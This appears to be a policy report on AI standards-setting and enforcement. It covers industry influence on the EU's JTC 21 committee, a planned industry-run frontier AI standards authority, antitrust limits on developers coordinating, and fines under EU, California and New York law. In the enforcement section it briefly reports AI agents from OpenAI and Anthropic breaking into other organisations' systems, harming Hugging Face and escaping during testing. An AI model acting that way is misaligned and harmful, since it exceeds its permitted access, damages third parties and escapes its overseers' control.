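This list probably covers less than half of the committee. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the membership at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. If there are 300 members, and they include all 78 of the listed people from companies and consultancies, those two groups could make up anywhere from 26% to 78% of the committee, depending on who the unlisted members are. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants have more reason to mention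 it than civil servants do, because they look for clients on LinkedIn.

A newer count seems to contradict the earlier one. In March 2025, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21. Two months earlier, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still the majority. The results are on a platform that outsiders can't access, and the Commission doesn't give exact percentages or the number of experts who replied.

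The two counts may differ mainly because of how consultants were labelled. If the 24 consultants on the LinkedIn list had called themselves independent, companies would have made up 38% of the list instead of a majority. Consultants don't have to publicly disclose who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which label is more accurate.

The national mirror committees may matter more, because they decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch committees. (Britain still takes part in CEN and CENELEC.) Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who made much the same point but turned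 out to "all have the same line manager".

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed on, so they can't simply vote as Microsoft would like, but they can choose how hard to argue for it. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. With so few authors, a single diligent expert from a consumer group could greatly influence a clause, if the group could afford to send one.

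### The price of a seat

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs, and national bodies charge membership fees. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Some of the other participants had been writing standards for twenty years.

Newcomers also have to learn how standards are worded. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A campaigner might get a paragraph on discrimination into a standard and discover later that every sentence in it uses "should". Companies could then ignore the paragraph and still claim to follow the standard.

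EU law tries to reduce this disadvantage by funding four organisations to take part. On average, the European Commission gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €366,000 to ETUC (workers), €833,000 to ECOS (the environment) and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards (small firms). That money covers standards for everything from toys to lifts. None of the four has a vote in JTC 21 or an automatic right to attend the ISO/IEC meetings, although more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

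They have gained some influence over how the committee works. ETUC and Small Business Standards persuaded it to set up the inclusiveness group in January 2023, and ETUC chairs it. ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards provides the convenor for the group that writes the standards on risk and quality management, which gives it a say in when that group has reached consensus. The minutes are secret, so it is much harder to tell which clauses any of them changed. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that participation was higher than usual but that its effect would only become clear after the votes.

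### How much error is acceptable?

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the risk that remains after a maker has taken precautions must be "acceptable". The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a committee that writes a procedure for Article 9 has to make moral choices, even if the finished clause looks purely mathematical.

Suppose a tool screens 500 job applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 250 applicants are qualified, and in the second 100 are. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. It therefore passes 225 people from the first group and 120 from the second.

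If the standard measures bias by error rates, the tool is fair, because it makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. If the standard compares the share of applicants who pass, which is 45% in the first group and 24% in the second, the tool looks badly biased against the second group. If it compares the share of those passing who are qualified, which is 89% in the first group and 67% in the second, the tool looks biased in the second group's favour. With groups like these, no tool that is better than chance can satisfy all three measures, so somebody has to choose which measure the standard uses.

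*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines the planned bias standard. Its author, James Davenport, convenes the working group responsible for the standard. In the outline, the entry for "Measures of bias" had the note "help welcomed". A committee that can't agree on a measure could tell each maker to choose a suitable one and document the choice. The maker of the hiring tool would then choose error rates, so this rule is less neutral than it sounds. According to *Standardised bias?*, the committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle such questions itself, but people whose interests diverge may never agree on them.

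A definition can also contain a value judgement. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, treats risk as risk to the organisation. Suppose a flaw in the hiring tool will wrongly reject 300 applicants. Fixing it would cost the maker €200,000, while the applicants' complaints would cost it €50,000. A maker that considers only its own risk could reasonably decide not to fix the flaw. Under the AI Act, the relevant risk is the harm to the applicants.

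According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The dispute took more than a year. The Commission later ruled 42001 unsuitable, partly because of how it defined risk. One expert who sat on both committees said nobody at ISO/IEC had challenged that definition until the European experts had to compare it with a law.

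### What engineers notice

People who have to apply a standard can spot requirements that won't work. Suppose a draft requires a chatbot to give the same answer every time a tester repeats a question. An engineer would know, as a lawyer might not, that most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so nearly all of them would fail. She might suggest asking each question 1,000 times and limiting the number of harmful answers. That would make the clause usable, but whether the limit should be one harmful answer or ten isn't an engineering question.

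The European Commission uses a similar argument to defend the companies' role. Members of its own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 adopted that rule, it would lose everyone who works for a maker of AI systems, which is a good reason not to copy the whole rule. But the committee could require members to name their employers and clients without excluding anybody.

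Consensus and national voting also limit what any one company can do. A firm that wants a weak clause has to persuade its rivals, its customers and most of the voting countries to accept it. These limits are weaker if one firm has people in several delegations, or if companies that normally compete want the same thing.

### Steel pipes and boiler parts

Two US Supreme Court cases show how companies can misuse a committee. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires inside a building. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head proposed that the code allow its plastic conduit, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then went to the association's annual meeting, where a simple majority of members present could reject it.

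Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's recruits included employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 to get the recruits there. At the meeting, its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

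The association's board found that nobody had broken its rules. A jury still held Allied liable under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court ruled that the company lacked the protection it would have had when lobbying a government. The Court said that Allied could have presented accurate scientific evidence to the association and argued its case vigorously, but could not pack the vote with people who shared its interest in keeping a rival out. The people the steel makers recruited had not come to debate the safety of plastic conduit, though the steel makers may have sincerely believed that it gave off dangerous fumes in a fire.

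*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a company, McDonnell & Miller, that did similar damage without winning a vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a widely used safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a small rival whose device had a time delay.

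A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who drafted the answer, and ASME sent it on its stationery. The answer suggested that such a device might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the answer to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though its volunteers had acted for someone else's benefit, reasoning that a standards body is in the best position to prevent such abuse.

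### A third of the seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards bodies, has rules meant to keep any one interest group from dominating the process. Each body must sort its committees' voting members into categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. For a safety standard, no category should normally have more than a third of the members. For other standards, none should have a majority. The body must also announce its projects, respond to objections and allow appeals.

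Companies accounted for 38% of the people on the JTC 21 list. That would exceed the limit on one category's share for a safety standard if all companies counted as one category, but they probably wouldn't, because a bank that buys AI systems, for example, is a user, not a producer. The limit also applies to people who vote, and the experts in JTC 21's working groups don't vote. Applying it to the mirror committees would make more difference, since industry has more than half the members in all three countries the campaigners examined.

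A limit on the share of seats wouldn't have been enough in either American case. Allied won at an open meeting after the expert panel had finished, and the first answer about Hydrolevel's device didn't need a committee vote. A balanced committee has to give final approval to the text, and someone without a commercial interest should check any official interpretation of it. Members' interests also have to be classified accurately, because a consultant with a secret client could otherwise take a general-interest seat.

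### Eighteen months late

The Commission first asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard that brings a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. The other standards were still under development, so makers of high-risk systems had no harmonised standard for how much risk or bias is acceptable.

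Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of slowing JTC 21 down on purpose. Nobody has proved this, and the argument over 42001 would have been much shorter if the companies' opponents had given in. Still, a company that wants the duties to start later has little reason to hurry. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Companies therefore have less to gain from further delay, unless they expect another postponement.

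None of these standards covers general-purpose models, the main product of the frontier developers. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models and was relying on the code of practice. If it does request them, JTC 21 could start from a text written by independent experts. JTC 21 often started from ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor for seven of those texts, and company employees had edited six of them.

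The European Commission could also write the rules for high-risk systems itself, because Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A similar power helped the drafters of the code of practice, but this one puts less pressure on JTC 21 if the Commission says it doesn't intend to use it.

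The Commission is also resisting calls to give the public access to the committee's papers. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before it lists a standard, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public may see the minutes and the list of participants. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

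## Standards bodies founded by the companies themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found, fund and run their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They would need only one another's agreement to pass a standard, whereas a company with employees on several national committees still needs other countries' votes to pass a European standard.

### From a post on X to a list of candidates

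Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July 2026. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he wanted to model it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, instead of creating a new federal agency. In his post on X, he did not specify whether the government would be a partner or the industry would run the body alone.

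The three companies at first wanted the government involved. The White House considered a joint body and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Stan reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Both accounts may be right. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further, so self-regulation was their second choice.

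OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. In 李's summary of that report, the authority would:

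1. support outside testing of models before release;
2. set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards;
4. set the qualifications that outside auditors need.

Many of those promises are vague, which specific standards could fix. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

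The group was considering at least four people for chief executive or chair. One was Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz who advised Trump's White House on AI until June 2026. Another was Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. The others were Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an investor. The group was also considering two scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. It had not yet approached all of these people.

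Policymakers in Washington would listen to a body led by any of these people, but some of them have ties that could make it less independent. METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes could end up advising a body that decides whether METR is qualified to evaluate them.

A news aggregator reported in October that the authority had formally launched. Neither the companies nor an established news outlet appears to have confirmed this, so in early December 2026 it is safer to regard the authority as a plan. The authority may also start too late for the first audits under the White House accord. The signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so they will probably choose auditors before the authority has certified any.

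### The forum they already have

The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to improve technical tests and build a public library of solutions. The Forum says its mandates are to identify good practices and support standards, advance research, and help its members and others share information.

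The forum mostly helps its members learn from one another. The authority would have more influence over what they do, because it would decide which models need an assessment, what the assessment involves and who is qualified to carry it out. A developer can ignore a library of good practices without consequence, but it could fail an assessment.

The forum could probably have taken on some of these tasks. One possible reason for creating a new body instead is that Meta belongs to the forum, and Zuckerberg has questioned the need for new AI regulation. A less flattering explanation, which 李 reports from someone who had worked with the forum, is that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The authority's rules will show which explanation fits better. If it can't penalise a member or publish a bad result, it will be little different from the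 forum.

### What FINRA can do that the authority can't

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms, and its power comes from Congress. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA may fine a firm, ban a broker from the industry or expel a member, which then has to stop dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, can change them and can overturn its penalties.

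| | FINRA | The AI authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it | Voluntary, with terms undecided |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None |
| Access to evidence | Can demand records and testimony from members | Undecided |
| Fines | Yes | Not set out, and members would have to agree to them by contract |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's business with the public | Would cost a company its membership but not its right to sell |

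Expulsion would also be hard to use. FINRA can expel one firm in 3,000 with little effect on its budget. If the AI authority had only its three founders as members and expelled one, it might lose a third of its budget and would no longer cover one of the most important developers. All three companies would know this when they wrote the rules and when they decided whether to follow them.

FINRA's history shows why supervision matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied dealers on Nasdaq, the American stock market, where prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, the dealers hardly ever quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. This held the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and the dealers kept the difference.

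FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police them. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to do so and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. So the industry had captured its self-regulator even though Congress had given that regulator real powers. Two economists could detect the problem because the prices were public, and a government agency could then make the association change. An AI authority that kept test results private and answered only to its members would have neither safeguard.

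American courts may also insist on supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because otherwise a private body could have closed a business on its own. If Congress gave the AI authority a similar power, a government agency would probably have to supervise it.

One of the founders now wants something closer to FINRA. In an essay published on 30 November, Dario Amodei called for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The authority could become one of those organisations. The government could then revoke its licence, which would give the authority a new reason to be strict.

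### Why nuclear operators put up with each other's inspections

The American nuclear industry regulated itself fairly well without FINRA's powers. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant and then grades it. The team includes staff from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO can't fine anyone and doesn't publish the grades, but the heads of the companies hear one another's grades at a yearly meeting. The one with the worst plant has to face peers whose own companies could suffer for his mistakes.

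The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, the companies believed that one more accident could turn the public against every plant in the country. They also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety, because American law requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance. INPO can't impose fines, but an insurer that the companies jointly own considers its grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade costs a company money.

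INPO also had the backing of a regulator. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing report, and the company's two top executives left. The company's leaders had much more reason to listen to INPO once a federal agency had closed the plant.

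The decline in emergency reactor shutdowns suggests that the industry became safer. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the commission had also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

AI developers depend on each other's safety only to a degree. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them, but after a smaller accident, a developer can profit by taking its rival's customers. The owners of nuclear plants competed little with one another in the 1980s, because most sold electricity in areas where nobody else could. An engineer could explain to another company how to prevent a fault without helping it win business. An AI company that explains how it made a model safer may also reveal to competitors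 how it made the model better.

AI also lacks INPO's other supports. No federal agency licenses frontier models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and AI developers have no joint insurer that can charge a careless member more. The companies could create such an insurer without much trust in each other, since each would have its own money at risk if another had an accident. The insurer would also do more to make INPO's method plausible for AI than peer pressure among three chief executives competing for the same customers would.

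### A rule that costs everyone the same

Even a well-run standards body can harm competition, because some safety costs hardly depend on a company's size. A developer with ten customers may need the same outside tests and round-the-clock incident team as one with ten million.

Suppose Larch sells $2 billion worth of AI services a year, and each of four small developers sells $50 million worth. All five make a 15% profit on sales. The authority then introduces rules that cost every developer $10 million a year.

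| | Larch | Each small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000 million | $50 million |
| Profit before the rules | $300 million | $7.5 million |
| Cost of the rules as a share of sales | 0.5% | 20% |
| Profit after the rules | $290 million | A loss of $2.5 million |

The small developers close. If Larch takes over half of their sales, it gains $100 million in sales and, at the same margin, $15 million in profit. The rules cost Larch $10 million, so it ends up $5 million better off than before. Larch might have supported the rules purely for safety, but it would have had a financial reason to support them even if it didn't care about safety.

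The rules might still be worth having. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the public is no safer because its developer is small. But there are ways to pay for the tests without putting small developers out of business. If the five companies split the same total of $50 million in proportion to their sales, each small developer would pay about $1.1 million and keep a profit of $6.4 million. Larch would pay about $45 million, so it would have a strong reason to oppose this split. Whoever writes the authority's fee schedule will have considerable influence over which companies can compete.

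The rules could also apply only to the most dangerous models. According to 李, the founders don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta's models or most open-source models, although the standards could cover models that reach the threshold later. The authority would set the threshold itself. Some people in the industry fear that this could keep out competitors, particularly open-source developers who may have no say in writing the standards.

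The authority could affect competitors that never joined it. If hospitals bought only AI systems checked by an auditor the authority had approved, a developer that refused to join would still be allowed to sell to hospitals, but none would buy from it. Steel makers misused a private code in a similar way in the Allied Tube case. A small developer's best protection would be a right to have its models assessed on the same terms as a founder's, with an appeal to someone the founders don't employ.

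### Cartel, moat or stopgap?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large developers of forming a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually by raising prices or selling less. Common rules for reporting accidents wouldn't fit that description, but an agreement to delay new models might. Gomez has an interest here. Cohere competes with all three founders, and its safety framework did poorly in SaferAI's ratings, so strict common standards would probably require more changes from Cohere than from them.

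Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), worries about combining new rules with permission for competitors to cooperate. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company's position from rivals. The $10 million cost in the example above is Larch's moat, but a rule that creates a moat can also protect the public.

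Senator Bernie Sanders makes the opposite objection and demands binding rules. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI until he resigned, made a similar point about self-policing in general. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that it is "no substitute for hard law" and leaves the companies a lot of freedom.

The companies can make a reasonable case that the authority would be better than what exists now:

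1. Developers now release new models so often that standards have to change quickly.
2. The people who understand the newest models mostly work for the developers, and government testers may lack the staff and money to keep up.
3. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI and may not do so soon.
4. So the developers should set common standards now instead of waiting.

Robinson, a critic, supports the first premise when he notes that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". Three companies could also agree much faster than Europe's standards committee, but partly because nobody else would have to agree. Objections from a parents' group or a small developer take up time, but some of them are right.

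The second premise supports lending engineers to CAISI, or funding it with a levy, as much as it supports a private authority. The third premise is true for now. Tam reports in *United States* that several bipartisan bills would require measures such as independent audits, incident reports and pre-release tests, but none has become law. Several states have acted in the meantime.

It is hard to predict whether the authority would make a federal law more or less likely. Legislators could copy its standards or use them as an excuse to wait, as they could with the voluntary promises. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the company supports a framework for federal law proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The founders could make that support more believable by requiring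 the authority, in its charter, to hand over its tests and records to a federal regulator as soon as one exists.

### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a private body's standards.

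In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without antitrust trouble. Mondaq suggests that much AI safety work resembles this, but that talks about model abilities, release dates or the pace of development are riskier. Applied to Larch and its rivals, that distinction looks roughly like this:

| What Larch does | Antitrust risk |
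|---|---|
| Warns rivals about a trick that defeats its model's safeguards | Low |
| Shares a report on agents that escaped from a test | Low |
| Agrees on a common safety test | Depends on whether the test unfairly shuts out other developers |
| Tells rivals when it will release its next model | High |
| Promises to delay its next model if they delay theirs | Very high |

Larch may delay its own model for as long as it likes. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it postponed the first stage of training its newest model by at least six weeks. The legal risk arises when one company's delay depends on another company's promise.

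A promise among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings dangerous. The Court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are left to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing makes them careless would be making much the same argument. Their lawyers could respond that safer models win more customers and so increase competition, but they couldn't be confident that a court would agree.

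### What a waiver would add

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei called the waiver narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. A waiver that covers few subjects can still permit something as important as a joint slowdown.

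Lehane says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need no waiver for their current talks on safety. If he is right, they also don't need one to write common tests or incident-reporting rules, provided the standards don't unfairly exclude competitors. The authority could then carry out the reported plan under existing law.

Congress was considering a more limited exemption, proposed by senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that legislators had added it to the annual defence bill. Companies can probably share most of this information already, so the exemption would mainly spare them from worrying about whether doing so is legal. It would not cover an agreement on pace.

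The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted the government to publish guidance. The chamber chose the experts and didn't say how many there were. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department, which can issue a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

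Guidance and letters tell companies what the government plans to do, but they don't stop anyone else from suing. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged agreement to slow AI down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The consumers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since making similar statements isn't illegal in itself. But a winning plaintiff can claim three times its losses, so company lawyers have reason to worry about a meeting on release dates.

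An antitrust exemption from Congress could remove that risk, but it could also take away a right to sue that rivals may need. In the Hydrolevel case, a small manufacturer was able to sue the standards body whose committee had harmed it. If the exemption covered the AI authority's standards as well as talks about pace, a small developer in the same position might have no remedy.

Stock exchanges have had protection from antitrust law, but they had to accept a supervisor in return. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix its members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC the power to review them. The SEC abolished the fixed commissions that same year. An AI authority with an antitrust waiver but no supervisor would have the same protection, and no one could overrule it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies'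 request for an exemption a ruse. Even if the request is sincere, Congress could slow frontier AI without letting competitors agree on anything, by setting the limit itself. Each developer would then have to obey it whether or not the others had promised to.

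## How a declaration or standard comes to be enforced

To enforce a rule, someone has to detect a possible breach, decide whether the rule was broken, and impose a penalty. The people who enforce a rule don't need to have written it. The 33 principles written by the group that met in New Orleans aren't binding on anyone, but California can fine a developer for breaking a safety framework the developer wrote.

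### When obeying is cheaper

A company that thinks only of money obeys a rule when:

*cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty + expected loss of reputation*

Suppose Larch now has a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larch's maximum fine is €600 million. If the chance that a breach is detected and proven is one in five, the expected fine is at most €120 million, and probably less, because the fine must be proportionate.

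Larch would break a rule that cost €150 million to follow, even if it expected the maximum fine, unless it also expected to lose at least €30 million through damage to its reputation. But in serious cases the AI Office may also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If Larch sells €5 billion worth of services there each year, a 2% chance of losing a year's sales adds €100 million to its expected losses.

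Many managers obey a rule because it is the law or because they agree with it, and the condition leaves out both motives. It is still useful for comparing rules with very different penalties.

### Promises as advertising

Consumer law can allow the state to enforce a promise that a company wrote itself, even without any AI law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

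In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Larger penalties usually require a second offence, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim but can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

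The FTC would have a strong case against a signatory of the September accord if the company told hospitals that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had looked at them. Its case would be weak against a company that promised "robust" controls and built poor ones. A company can also withdraw a promise by announcing the change, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Another limit is that this law protects customers, and the victims of an AI accident may never have bought anything from the company. The harm OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face did not depend on whether anyone there had read OpenAI's safety policy.

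### What signing the EU code changes

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice. The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the AI Act, not for breaking the code itself. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories can show that they obey the Act by following the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's guidelines warned that companies that don't sign the code might receive more requests for information.

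When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the code into account. Article 101 doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that made an honest mistake could hope for a smaller fine, but if a company signed the code and then ignored it, the Commission might treat its signature as evidence that it knew what to do.

The Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, though Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Some questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission can fine a company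 as much for a misleading answer as for a breach.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

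Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the Commission needs staff who can look for incidents themselves. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office has just over 40 people.

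The Commission may also struggle to prove there was a breach. The agents escaped during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies, but on 9 November Virkkunen was still speaking of investigations as a possible next step.

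*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter to the European Council in which CeSIA and two other campaign groups urge EU leaders to back full enforcement, up to fines and removing models from the market. The groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

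### Fines for breaking one's own rules

Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the legislature lists the subjects that a safety framework must cover, the developer writes the framework, and the state can punish the developer for not following it. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

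The fines are far smaller than Europe's. With the same one-in-five chance of detection, the comparison for Larch looks like this:

| Law | Who writes the detail | Maximum fine | Expected fine, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a company that follows the code | Independent experts | €600 million | €120 million |
| California SB 53 | Larch | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | Larch | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | $200,000, then $600,000 |

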